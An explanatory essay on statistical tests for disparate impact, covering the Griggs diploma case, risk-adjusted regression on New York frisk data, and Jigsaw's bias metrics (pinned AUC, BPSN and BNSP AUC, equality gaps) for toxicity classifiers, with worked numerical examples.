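US law calls this disparate impact, meaning that a rule harms a protected group without adequate justification. Disparate treatment is deliberate discrimination. Testing for each requires different statistical controls. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, quote an argument by the legal scholar Ian Ayres. If we tested an employer like Duke Power by comparing black and white applicants with the same schooling, the racial gap in hiring would probably shrink. But the disputed diploma rule did its harm through the difference in schooling, which this comparison removes.

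In *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, a later version of the same work, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues turn the case into a small model. Half the employees are black and half are white, and half of all employees have diplomas. Experience is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and is unrelated to race or schooling. Employees with diplomas get promoted with a probability equal to their experience, and those without diplomas never get promoted. The correlation between being black and having a diploma is ρ, which is negative in a case like Griggs.

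If ρ is −0.4, 70% of white employees and 30% of black employees have diplomas. Diploma holders have a 50% chance of promotion on average, so the company promotes 35% of its white employees and 15% of its black ones. Among people with equal experience, the average gap is ρ/2, or 20 percentage points against black employees. Controlling for the diploma reduces the gap to zero.

The keyword filter in the invented example of two groups and one slur treats the slur the way this company treated a missing diploma.

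### Too few controls and too many

A raw gap can mislead through omitted-variable bias, when a comparison leaves out something that legitimately affects the decision and differs between groups. Suppose loan officers look at payment history, which correlates with race, but the researcher has no record of it. The lending data can then suggest discrimination where there is none. Davidson and colleagues had a similar worry when they compared only tweets containing the same word.

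Included-variable bias is the opposite error, in which the researcher controls for something through which the unfairness operates and so removes part of what the test should measure. It can also hide deliberate discrimination. Jung and colleagues mention redlining, the historical practice of refusing mortgages to people in minority neighbourhoods. A study that compared only applicants from the same neighbourhood would have missed this discrimination.

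A classifier that reads only text gives identical posts identical scores, whoever wrote them. A researcher who controlled for every word and the order of the words would therefore find no gap between groups, however crude the classifier was. Controlling for one slur is less extreme, but each further word controlled for brings the comparison closer to a test that every text-only classifier would pass.

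Leaving out every suspicious control can also mislead. Ayres had also studied the rules for allocating donated kidneys, which favoured patients whose antigens closely matched the donor's. More white patients had close matches. Ayres did not control for the degree of matching, and Bornholz and Heckman (2004) objected in *Measuring Disparate Impacts and Extending Disparate Impact Doctrine to Organ Transplantation* that this produced only "a test for disparity". A closer match generally makes a transplant last longer, so it may justify some of the gap. Bornholz and Heckman pointed out that Griggs itself made "business necessity" the standard and allowed employers to use requirements that predict performance.

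The choice of controls can change the result a great deal. Harvard Law Record's *Ayres uncovers hidden bias in racial stats* describes a lending analysis in which dropping the disputed variables raised the t-statistic for Hispanic borrowers from 1.54, which is not significant by the usual standard, to 7.62. As a compromise in such cases, Ayres proposed keeping the variable but capping its weight at a level the decision maker can justify. However, any particular cap is hard to defend.

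Similarly, a slur is some evidence of abuse, so ignoring it would be a mistake, but a classifier can give it far more weight than it deserves.

### Comparing people at equal risk

Jung and colleagues propose risk-adjusted regression, which controls for a variable only to the extent that it predicts the outcome the decision maker legitimately cares about. They demonstrate the method on frisks by the New York police, in which an officer pats down a stopped person's outer clothing. The legitimate purpose of a frisk is to find weapons.

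First, they estimate each person's risk, μ, which is the probability that a frisk would turn up a weapon:

μ = P(weapon found if frisked | everything recorded beforehand, including race)

Jung and colleagues include race because leaving out a group characteristic can distort the estimate. For instance, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model that ignores gender overstates women's risk. Nobody knows whether the people whom officers didn't frisk had weapons, so Jung and colleagues fit the model on frisked people and apply it to everyone, assuming that people with the same recorded characteristics carry weapons at the same rate whether or not officers frisk them.

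The second step compares the groups at equal risk with a logistic regression:

log odds of a frisk = θ_group + g(μ)

The odds are the probability of a frisk divided by the probability of no frisk. The function g describes how frisks rise with risk, and the analyst can choose a flexible form for it. With θ set to zero for white people, the exponential of θ for another group is that group's odds of a frisk divided by the odds for white people of equal risk. Clothing, behaviour and the other recorded details enter the regression only through μ.

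In the third step, Jung and colleagues check how much the result depends on what the officers noticed but did not record, such as a nervous answer that might be a good reason for a frisk. They assume an unrecorded yes-or-no factor that raises both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. They vary how strong its effects are and how common it is in each group, recompute the disparity, and report the smallest and largest results.

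The slur example shows why the method is appealing and how much information it requires. Suppose the wording of each post is enough to tell insults from reclaimed uses, so that every post has a risk of either 0 or 1. The rate at which the classifier flags a group's posts with a risk of 0 is then its false positive rate for that group, and comparing these rates reveals the disparity that the word-only comparison hid.

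But suppose the analyst knows only who wrote each post and whether it contains the slur. Group A's posts with the slur all get a risk of 10%, and group B's all get 60%. No post from group B has the same risk as group A's posts with the slur, so the analyst has nothing to compare them with. The regression would still produce an estimate, but the analyst's choice of g would determine it.

### 2.2 million stops

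The New York data covered 2.2 million pedestrian stops between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. Jung and colleagues trained their risk model on frisks from the first two years and used it to estimate disparities in the last two. The table gives the odds of being frisked relative to the odds for white pedestrians.

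| Controls | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The ordinary regression, in the second row, removes most of the raw disparity. Its controls include details such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded as a reason for suspicion. These details correlate with race but poorly predict whether someone has a weapon. Controlling for them treats officers' reliance on them as legitimate, much as controlling for diplomas would have treated Duke Power's diploma requirement as legitimate.

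The risk-adjusted disparity is larger than the raw one because the white people officers stopped were more likely to be armed. The model estimated that 2.7% of them carried weapons, compared with 1.5% of the black people and 1.7% of the Hispanic people. If officers had frisked people according to risk, they would have frisked white people more often.

A simulation supports this reading. Jung and colleagues generated 10 million artificial stops in which the probability of a frisk did not depend directly on race. Black and Hispanic people still faced 1.6 and 1.7 times the odds of a frisk at equal risk, because the artificial officers relied on characteristics that differed by race and were weakly related to risk. The ordinary regression showed almost no disparity, which is correct if the question is whether the officers used race. Risk-adjusted regression gave estimates close to the true 1.6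 and 1.7. A text classifier can likewise have a disparate impact without receiving the author's race.

The real disparities also remained when the team allowed for an unrecorded factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. Jung and colleagues chose tripling after they hid 20 recorded circumstances from the artificial data and found that the resulting range still contained the true disparity, so it is a plausible but unproven limit. The later version instead measures the error as the average gap between true and estimated risk. In the precincts where the fewest stops were of white people, an average error of 0.7 percentage points might be enough to reverse the disparity. That would be a large error, since only about 1.7% of people carry weapons.

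A single average can also hide a gap between groups that reverses from one risk level to another. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than low-risk black people, but the reverse was true among high-risk people. Which group fared worse overall depends on how the analyst averages across risk levels. A classifier could likewise be harsher on one group's harmless posts and on another group's borderline ones.

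### Why the success rate of decisions can mislead

The economist Gary Becker proposed testing for bias by comparing how decisions turn out, which avoids having to choose controls. If a bank's black borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank has presumably been demanding more of black applicants.

Jung and colleagues show how this can fail even when the bank is fair. In their example, white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and black applicants either 99% or 50%. The bank lends to everyone with at least a 90% chance. Its white borrowers then repay 95% of the time and its black borrowers 99%, which looks like a stricter standard for black applicants although the cutoff is the same. The repayment rate averages over everyone who got a loan, and most borrowers may be far from the cutoff, or margin. This problem, infra-marginality, also affects false positive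 rates.

For an abuse classifier, the equivalent of the repayment rate is the share of flagged posts that are abusive. With the keyword filter, it is 10% for group A and 60% for group B. This suggests that the filter flags group A's posts on weaker evidence, but we can't tell from these rates whether the standards differ. A moderator who knew both groups' habits and flagged every post with at least a 10% chance of being abusive would flag exactly the same posts.

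Risk-adjusted regression avoids the problem by comparing cases that looked equally risky before the decision, if the risk estimates are good enough.

### The word on the path from group to flag

A causal diagram separates two effects of conditioning on the word. One arrow runs from group to word, because some groups use the word more, and another runs from word to flag, because the classifier reacts to it. Much of the keyword filter's disparity arises through this path. Looking only at posts that contain the word blocks the path, so differences in word use can no longer produce a difference in flags.

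The first arrow requires only an association between group and word; race need not cause anyone to write the word. Similarly, Jung and colleagues' model of Griggs needs only a correlation between race and diplomas, and they doubt that anyone can rigorously define the causal effect of race.

Blocking the path through the slur seems sensible if the question is whether a classifier also penalises other features of a group's language. But the writer's intent also affects whether the word appears, so the diagram needs an arrow from intent to word. This makes the word a collider, a variable with arrows coming in from two causes. Selecting on a collider generally makes its causes statistically dependent, even if they were independent before.

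Take two new groups that write 10,000 posts each, 200 of them hostile. Intent is unrelated to group. In each group, 20 of the hostile posts contain a slur. The groups differ only in friendly use:

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts with the slur | 20 | 20 |
| Friendly posts with the slur | 180 | 5 |
| Share of all posts that are hostile | 2% | 2% |
| Share of posts with the slur that are hostile | 10% | 80% |

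A perfect classifier flags 2% of each group's posts. Among posts with the slur, it flags 10% of group C's and 80% of group D's. The simple comparison correctly shows no bias, while controlling for the slur introduces the difference in base rates that it was supposed to remove. Even a researcher who only wants to know about the rest of the language can't attribute the whole remaining gap to that language, because part of it may come from intent.

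Conditioning would do no harm of this kind if group C used the slur nine times as often as group D in both friendly and hostile posts, because the hostile share would then be the same in both groups. Ordinary swear words might come close to that pattern, but reclaimed slurs don't, because reclamation raises a group's friendly use of a slur without a matching rise in hostile use.

### If the policy bans the word

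Conditioning on the word has one very good defence. Suppose a platform bans a slur outright, in jokes and quotations as well as in insults. Every post with the word then breaks the rules, and the word rate is the rate of violations. A group that writes the word ten times as often should get ten times as many flags for it. In the formula for the gap among posts with the word, the share a that counts as abusive is 100% in both groups, so the term for harmless posts disappears and the gap is

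t_A − t_B

This is the difference in how often the classifier catches violations. Any gap is unequal enforcement, and equal rates show that enforcement is even.

Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011) formalised this defence in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*. They use the same formula that counted the keyword filter's whole gap as "explained" by the word. They argue that a fair classifier should remove only the unexplained, or "bad", part of a gap, because removing more would discriminate in the opposite direction.

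In their example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to an invented university, where 80% of the women apply to medicine and 80% of the men apply to computer science. Medicine accepts 20% of its applicants and computer science accepts 40%, regardless of sex. The university therefore accepts 36% of the men and 24% of the women, a gap explained entirely by the choice of programme.

In a second version, each programme favours men. Medicine accepts 25% of men and 15% of women, and computer science accepts 45% of men and 35% of women. Overall, the university accepts 41% of men and 19% of women, a gap of 22 points. To find the explainable part of the gap, Žliobaitė and colleagues average the men's and women's rates in each programme, assuming that bias helps about as many men as it hurts women. The averages are again 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science, so programme choice explains 12 points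 and the other 10 are bad discrimination.

Žliobaitė and colleagues also leave it to the law or to experts to decide which variable may explain a gap. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) gives education as a possible explanation for a gap in acceptance rates between natives and immigrants, but the Supreme Court refused to accept education as a justification in Griggs. The formula is the same in both cases, but the relevance of education to the decision differs.

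If a policy bans a word outright, controlling for that word is justified because the policy makes it relevant. Under Jigsaw's definition of toxicity or LlamaGuard's policy, however, a slur is evidence of a violation but isn't enough on its own to be one. ShieldGemma's policy comes closer to a ban.

Žliobaitė and colleagues also assume that the historical decisions contain no redlining, meaning discrimination through a variable like postcode. Training labels can easily violate this assumption for a slur. If annotators marked friendly uses as abusive because they contained the slur, the labels would discriminate through the slur as redlining does through postcode, and the method of Žliobaitė and colleagues would count the resulting difference as explained.

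Even if a platform really does ban a word, the ban itself can still be challenged. Duke Power could have applied its diploma rule with perfect consistency and still lost. Žliobaitė and colleagues describe a consultancy that rejected job applicants with criminal records and similarly lost in court, because the records correlated with race and the court considered a conviction irrelevant at that stage of hiring. A platform can reasonably say that a flat ban is easier to apply consistently and spares moderators from guessing at an author's race or intent. Someone could still ask, as US courts do of employers, whether another workable rule would serve the same purpose with less harm to the group. Conditioning on the word can't help answer that question, because it takes the ban as given.

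The comparison with employers is only an analogy, and the statistical error would be the same without disparate impact law. That law covers areas such as employment and housing, and its future is uncertain. Banks et al. (2026) note in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* that President Trump has issued an executive order condemning the doctrine and telling agencies to stop relying on it.

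### A frisk finds a weapon, but nothing finds abuse

Jung and colleagues chose frisks partly because they have a "well-measured outcome". The officer either finds a weapon or doesn't, and the officer's opinion of the person has little influence on the result. Whether a post is abusive can't be checked this way, because the only outcome data are labels from people who read the post, and they often disagree about slurs.

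In some ways a text classifier is easier to audit than a police officer. The police data contain outcomes only for people whom officers chose to frisk, but annotators can label posts that the classifier didn't flag. An officer may also act on something that nobody wrote down, whereas an auditor can get all the text that the classifier received.

The missing information is usually who wrote the post, to whom, and how the two know each other, all of which affect what the post means. Whether its absence excuses a classifier's errors depends on what the auditor is testing. The gap may excuse the model, but the platform chose to decide from the text alone, and in a disparate impact case that choice would be part of the practice under review.

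Bad labels are a more serious problem, because they can bring back included-variable bias even when no one chooses a bad control. Suppose the annotators in the invented example treat the slur as proof of abuse and label all 330 posts containing it as abusive. The estimated risk is then 100% for each of those posts and 0% for every other post. The keyword filter appears to make no mistakes, and the risk-adjusted disparity is zero, even though 282 of the filter's flags are wrong.

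The sensitivity analysis wouldn't reveal the error. In the later version, Jung and colleagues allow the estimated risks to be wrong, but they require the average risk among frisked people in each group to match the share found to have weapons. That ties the estimates to a fact about who had weapons. Applied to these labels, the same requirement would fix the average risk of group A's flagged posts at 100%, when the true figure is 10%.

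## Holding the label fixed: identity words in Wikipedia comments and the Jigsaw metrics

Jigsaw, the developer of Perspective, compared posts that share a label rather than posts that share a word. Its researchers compared harmless comments with other harmless comments, and toxic comments with other toxic ones. They also grouped comments differently, by the identity that the text mentions, regardless of who wrote it.

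Perspective's users noticed the problem before Jigsaw did. Roberts (2017), in *Google’s Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias*, repeated the tech site Engadget's finding that Perspective gave "I am a gay black woman" a toxicity score of 87% and "I am a man" a very low one. Jigsaw slides hosted by Data Council show a score of 0.82 for a sentence announcing the start of the Gay and Lesbian Film Festival.

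Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* explains why the developers missed this. The model had done well on its test data, and Jigsaw had already audited the raters' labels. A second audit found that raters had labelled as toxic most of the training comments that contained identity terms for race, religion and gender. Google considers those labels correct, but thinks the training data had too few harmless comments with these words for the model to learn that the words themselves are neutral.

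### What the Wikipedia comments contained

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied the problem with 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. They kept another 31,866 for testing. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments. Since 9.6% of comments were toxic, the share of comments with "gay" that were toxic must be about

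3% × 9.6% / 0.5% = 57.6%

Zhang and colleagues counted directly in the released data and got almost the same figure:

| Word | Share labelled toxic | Comments containing it |
|---|---|---|
| gay | 57.4% | 868 |
| homosexual | 34.4% | 202 |
| Mexican | 21.6% | 116 |
| blind | 14.8% | 257 |
| black | 13.1% | 1,123 |
| All comments | 9.6% | 159,686 |

In this corpus, most comments containing "gay" were toxic, but far fewer than half of those containing "black" were. Google's account may describe a different training set, or it may be too general.

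Of the 868 comments containing "gay", 57.4% were toxic. A perfect classifier would flag that share of them and fewer than a tenth of the other comments, so a gap in flag rates would not be evidence of bias here. The bias showed in the high scores given to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Only about 370 of the comments with "gay" were harmless, so a model could do fairly well in training by treating the word as a sign of toxicity. Comment length made the problem worse, because toxic comments tend to be short, as are harmless sentences of this kind.

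Dixon and colleagues say that a model has unintended bias if it performs better on comments containing some identity terms than on comments containing others. They distinguish this from unfairness, which depends on how the model is used. Suppose a model gives every comment containing "gay" a high toxicity score. If a website deletes high-scoring comments, it becomes harder to discuss gay people there. But if moderators review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others.

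### A test set with the answers built in

To measure the bias, Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates and filled them with about 50 identity terms. "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" is harmless and "I hate all ___" is toxic, whichever term fills the blank. This gave them 77,000 examples, half of them toxic.

Each term appears in the same sentences, half of which are abusive, so the abuse rate given the word is 50% for every term. The word-only comparison requires equal rates, which are rare in real posts. Because the surrounding words are also the same, if a classifier flags more harmless sentences with "gay" than with "Canadian", the identity term must be the reason. The labels also don't depend on raters. However, the sentences are much simpler than most of what people write online.

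To remedy this, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, enough to bring the toxic share for each of the worst-affected terms into line with the overall share among comments of similar length. They assumed that encyclopedia text is harmless, and 99.5% of the 1,000 passages they checked were. As a control, they trained other models with 4,620 randomly chosen article passages to test whether any extra data would help.

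They trained each model ten times and chose thresholds at which the false positive and false negative rates were equal on ordinary comments. They then added up how far each term's false positive rate on the templates was from the overall rate. The sum was 74.1 for the original model, 77.7 for the control and 52.9 with the targeted examples. With about 50 terms and rates between 0 and 1, the sum for a single run can't exceed 50, so these sums presumably cover all ten runs. If so, the average difference per term fell from about 15 percentage points to about 11. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed.

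A smaller spread in error rates doesn't by itself make a classifier good. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model that gives every sentence the same prediction has no spread.

### Pinned AUC

False positive rates depend on the threshold, but people who use these models often sort comments by score instead of applying one. Dixon and colleagues therefore wanted a measure that doesn't need a threshold. The usual one is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A model that ranks every such pair correctly has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

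Calculating AUC separately for each identity term doesn't reliably detect bias, as Dixon and colleagues showed with an invented model that scores comments containing "tall", "average" or "short". The model gives higher scores to all comments with "short", both harmless and toxic. Within each group it still ranks the toxic comments above most of the harmless ones, so all three groups have an AUC of 0.93. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) makes the same objection.

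The problem also appears in other fields. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, trained a model on data from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Its AUC was slightly higher for black defendants (0.74) than for white ones (0.70). But the model ranked a black defendant who didn't reoffend as safer than a white violent reoffender only 60% of the time, compared with 81% when the races were reversed.

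Dixon and colleagues proposed pinned AUC as a solution. They mixed equal numbers of comments from the group of interest and from the whole dataset, then calculated one AUC for the mixture. In the invented example, pinned AUC was 0.84 for "tall" and "average" and 0.79 for "short". The lower value correctly identifies "short" as the group with inflated scores.

### How deleting comments improved the score

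Two years later, much the same team withdrew the recommendation. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) showed that the measure works only if every group has the same share of toxic comments. That is true of the templates but almost never of real comments.

Pinned AUC is an average over pairs of one harmless and one toxic comment, and these pairs come in four kinds. Call the comments from the whole dataset the background. Write B⁻ and B⁺ for the numbers of harmless and toxic background comments in the mixture, and S⁻ and S⁺ for the numbers in the subgroup, such as comments with "gay". The total number of pairs is N = (B⁻ + S⁻)(B⁺ + S⁺), and

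pinned AUC = (B⁻B⁺/N) × AUC(harmless background, toxic background)
+ (S⁻S⁺/N) × AUC(harmless subgroup, toxic subgroup)
+ (S⁻B⁺/N) × AUC(harmless subgroup, toxic background)
+ (B⁻S⁺/N) × AUC(harmless background, toxic subgroup)

If the model rates comments as too toxic when they contain "gay", the misranked pairs are mainly in the third line, which pairs harmless comments containing "gay" with toxic comments that don't. The weight of that line depends on how many harmless comments in the test data contain "gay".

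Borkan and colleagues tested this on the first public version of Perspective's toxicity model. The template set had 1,514 sentences with "gay", half of them toxic. They deleted a random half of the harmless ones, which left 1,136 sentences, about two-thirds of them toxic. Averaged over 100 such deletions, the model's pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91. The same model appeared less biased because the deletions had removed some of the sentences it handled badly.

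The decomposition accounts for the whole increase. The table below uses the old model's scores for "gay" from the team's other 2019 paper. The background figure of 0.95 is an assumption based on the 0.952 that Dixon and colleagues reported for a similar model on all the templates.

| Pair | Old model's AUC | Weight before deletion | Weight after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless background, toxic background | about 0.95 | 25% | 26% |
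| Harmless "gay", toxic "gay" | 0.98 | 25% | 23% |
| Harmless "gay", toxic background | 0.57 | 25% | 17% |
| Harmless background, toxic "gay" | 1.00 | 25% | 34% |
| Weighted average | | 0.875 | 0.909 |

None of the four AUCs changes, but the worst one loses a third of its weight.

On the full template set, the old model had a pinned AUC of 0.87 for "gay" and 0.91 for "lesbian". After the deletion both were at 0.91, a distortion large enough to make an auditor think the model treated the two words equally well. Real comments with "gay" are also mostly toxic, which is why the team chose that word, so pinned AUC would understate the bias where Jigsaw most needed to find it.

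### Five measures in place of one

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed reporting the parts separately. For these measures, the background is every comment outside the subgroup. Take eight invented comments with these scores:

| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Comments with "gay" | 0.40, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.90 |
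| Background | 0.10, 0.55 | 0.60, 0.85 |

Three of the measures are AUCs, which count how often the toxic comment in a pair has the higher score:

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments with "gay". All four pairs are in the right order, so it is 1.
- Background-positive, subgroup-negative AUC, or BPSN AUC, compares toxic background comments with harmless comments with "gay". ("Positive" means toxic here and "negative" means harmless.) The harmless comment at 0.70 outscores the toxic one at 0.60, so three of four pairs are right and the value is 0.75.
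- Background-negative, subgroup-positive AUC, or BNSP AUC, compares harmless background comments with toxic comments with "gay". All four pairs are right, so it is 1.

A low BPSN AUC suggests that the classifier will produce false positives for the group. In the example, any threshold low enough to flag both toxic background comments also flags a harmless comment containing "gay". A low BNSP AUC suggests that the classifier will miss toxic comments about the group.

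The other two measures, the average equality gaps, compare comments with the same label. The negative gap is the probability that a harmless comment from the subgroup scores higher than a harmless one from the background, minus one half. Here the subgroup comment scores higher in three of four pairs, so the gap is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. The positive gap makes the same comparison among toxic comments and is also 0.25. Both gaps range from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means neither set of comments tends to score higher.

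Now suppose that toxic comments with "gay" are three times as common, so that there are three copies of each. The toxic share of the subgroup rises from 50% to 75%. BPSN AUC and the negative gap don't change, because they don't use these comments. Subgroup AUC, BNSP AUC and the positive gap don't change either, because each count triples along with its total (for subgroup AUC, from 4 correct pairs out of 4 to 12 out of 12). But pinned AUC, with a background sample the same size as the subgroup and no "gay" comments in it, rises from 15 correct pairs in 16 (0.94) to 58 in 60 (0.97).

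Each of the five measures draws its comments from sets defined by label and group, so the number of comments in a set affects how precisely we can estimate the measure, but not its true value. This holds only if any added comments resemble those already in the set. If toxic comments about gay people became more common and also subtler, the measures that use them would change.

The measures can miss differences between groups' scores. If two groups have the same false positive rate at every threshold, the negative gap is zero, but a gap of zero guarantees equal rates at only one threshold somewhere between the extremes. Borkan and colleagues simulated a subgroup whose scores had the same centre as the background's but a wider spread, and all five measures were nearly perfect. An operator who uses a single threshold should still calculate the false positive rates at that threshold.

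### Less bias, or only fewer misranked pairs

Borkan and colleagues compared Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth, which Jigsaw had trained with extra harmless examples. On the templates, the results for the worst-affected terms were:

| Term | BPSN AUC, old and new | Negative gap, old and new |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43, 0.91 | 0.50, 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57, 0.84 | 0.48, 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67, 0.98 | 0.47, 0.41 |
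| transgender | 0.93, 0.99 | 0.41, 0.32 |

The old model usually scored a harmless sentence with "homosexual" higher than a toxic sentence about somebody else, while the new one rarely did. But a negative gap of 0.47 means that the new model still scored a harmless sentence with "gay" higher than another harmless sentence in 97% of pairs, down from 98%. The extra examples did lower the scores of harmless sentences with "gay" enough to put most of them below the toxic sentences. This may be good enough for a site that only deletes comments above a well-chosen threshold, but a site that sorts by score would still rank harmless comments mentioning gay people above nearly all other harmless comments.

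AUCs and gaps can disagree because an AUC also improves when a model gets better at detecting toxicity overall. *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (Nanda, Gowal and Uesato, 2021) compared several ways of training a model on a mixture of human labels and less reliable machine-made ones. The models with the best overall AUC also had the best subgroup and BPSN AUCs. Yet their negative gaps barely differed. In every model, a harmless comment from an identity group outscored another harmless comment about 68% of the time. A small gap doesn't show that a model detects toxicity well, since a classifier that assigns random scores gets a perfect gap of zero.

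For a test on real text, Borkan and colleagues released 1.8 million comments from online forums with toxicity labels. For 450,000 of them, raters also marked which identities the comment referred to, so a remark about same-sex marriage counts as mentioning gay people even if it doesn't use the word "gay". Raters had labelled 8% of all comments toxic, but 28% of those about homosexuality and 21% of those about transgender people, and such differences make pinned AUC unreliable.

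Both models did worse on these comments than on the templates. The new model improved on comments of under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had concentrated its extra examples, but its performance on the full set changed little. It didn't improve on comments mentioning black or Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no examples.

### Perspective in its last month

All these scores are now historical. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access to Perspective in February 2026, ahead of the tool's shutdown at the end of the year. Jigsaw cites falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason for the shutdown and offers no direct help with moving to another. Chance and Chang already treat Perspective as a legacy baseline for testing its successors.

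Even before the closure, a Perspective score was hard to reproduce. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users reliable version numbers. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of text prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. To keep some record, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Anyone can still calculate BPSN AUCs from those scores where the datasets have labels, but nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to score a new sentence.

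Base rates also affected what a score meant. Jigsaw scaled the scores to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of toxicity in such a dataset. In a forum where 8% of comments are toxic, the same score would mean about a 44% chance. A customer who read the score as a probability and deleted everything above 0.9 could have deleted many harmless comments.

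### If the labels are wrong

Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that their measures assume reliable labels and that this assumption doesn't always hold. Suppose a rater labels the harmless comment that scored 0.70, one of the eight invented comments, as toxic just because it contains "gay". The comment that scored 0.40 is then the only one in the subgroup labelled harmless. BPSN AUC rises from 0.75 to 1 and the negative gap falls from 0.25 to 0, so neither measure shows the bias any longer, just as the keyword filter's mistakes no longer showed when annotators labelled every post with the slur as abusive.

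This can't happen on the templates, which is a strong reason to trust the 0.57 for "gay". Google's audit of the training labels gives some reassurance about real comments too, but the auditors' judgements are also labels. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that LGBTQ+ people are more likely than others to flag a random comment from Reddit, Twitter or 4chan as toxic, so the 57.4% might have been different if other people had labelled the comments.

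Hartmann and colleagues add that Jigsaw didn't document who Perspective's annotators were, so outsiders can measure a disparity but can't trace it to the annotators. Jigsaw's published definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the instructions let annotators label a comment toxic if it was either.

### Mentioning a group and belonging to it

Jigsaw groups comments by the identities they mention, so its "gay" subgroup includes a comment that attacks gay people but not a gay author's comment about football. Dixon and colleagues chose this approach because developers usually don't know who wrote a comment. As a result, researchers can't use these measures to directly answer the question that Davidson and colleagues asked about black and white Twitter users.

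An auditor who does know the authors can get part of the way by bringing back the word rate. Suppose a classifier flags 40% of harmless posts with "gay" and 2% of other harmless posts, whoever wrote them. If the word appears in 5% of one group's harmless posts and 0.5% of another's, their false positive rates are

5% × 40% + 95% × 2% = 3.9%

0.5% × 40% + 99.5% × 2% = 2.2%

The classifier's response to the word produces almost twice as many wrongful flags per harmless post for the first group as for the second. This calculation requires knowing how often each group's harmless posts contain the word, which requires labels for both groups of authors. It also assumes that the classifier treats both groups' uses of the word alike.

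### Harmless posts that look worse

Comments with the same label can still differ in how hard they are to classify. A harmless comment mentioning gay people might quote an insult to object to it, or describe harassment. Such a comment is harder to classify than a harmless remark about gardening, even for a classifier that ignores the word "gay".

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, give conditions under which comparing cases with the same label works. Under what they call label shift, one group may have more toxic posts than another, but harmless posts are similar across groups, and so are toxic posts. If posts with the same label differ between groups, which they call presentation shift, even the best possible classifier can have unequal error rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel make a related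 point about AUC, which depends on how risk is distributed within a group as well as on the quality of decisions.

The templates avoid presentation shift because every term appears in the same sentences. With real comments, a low BPSN AUC could come from the word or from the text around it. In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) separated these explanations for words that were unusually common in tweets with high Perspective scores. They replaced "person" with each word in 33 fixed sentences and checked whether the score changed. It rose for "muslim", so the model was reacting to the word and not only to the hostile tweets around it.

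Label shift alone is still not enough, because Pfohl and colleagues also require that the model make no use of group membership. A model can't meet that condition with Jigsaw's groups, since a comment belongs to a group when its text mentions the identity, and the classifier reads that text. A model that predicts Wikipedia's labels as accurately as possible will use the word "gay" as evidence. If a comment's other words are ten times as common in harmless comments as in toxic ones, its chance of being toxic is about 1% given the overall toxic share of 9.6%, and about 12% given the 57.4% share among comments with "gay". Both estimates are correct for this corpus if the other words are equally good evidence in both cases, yet the difference would raise the negative gap above zero.

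The share of toxic comments in the test data therefore doesn't affect the five measures, but what the classifier learned from the share in the training data does. Under Jigsaw's definition, the extra 11 points for a harmless comment are unintended bias, but someone who only wanted to minimize errors on Wikipedia comments would keep them. Zhang and colleagues went further than Jigsaw and reweighted the training comments so that an identity word would no longer predict the label.

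## Treating the corpus's own rate as the bias: the reweighting proposal of 2020

The 57.4% abuse rate for "gay" comes from 868 Wikipedia comments and is partly a result of how researchers collected them. A classifier that learns this rate may be learning as much about the collection as about the word. Zhang and colleagues treat the whole difference between a word's abuse rate and the corpus average as bias.

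### How collection changes an abuse rate

Random samples contain very little abuse. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, had annotators label 240,000 random tweets from one day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average, 0.7% were hateful. At that rate, a researcher would have to label about 143,000 tweets to find 1,000 hateful ones.

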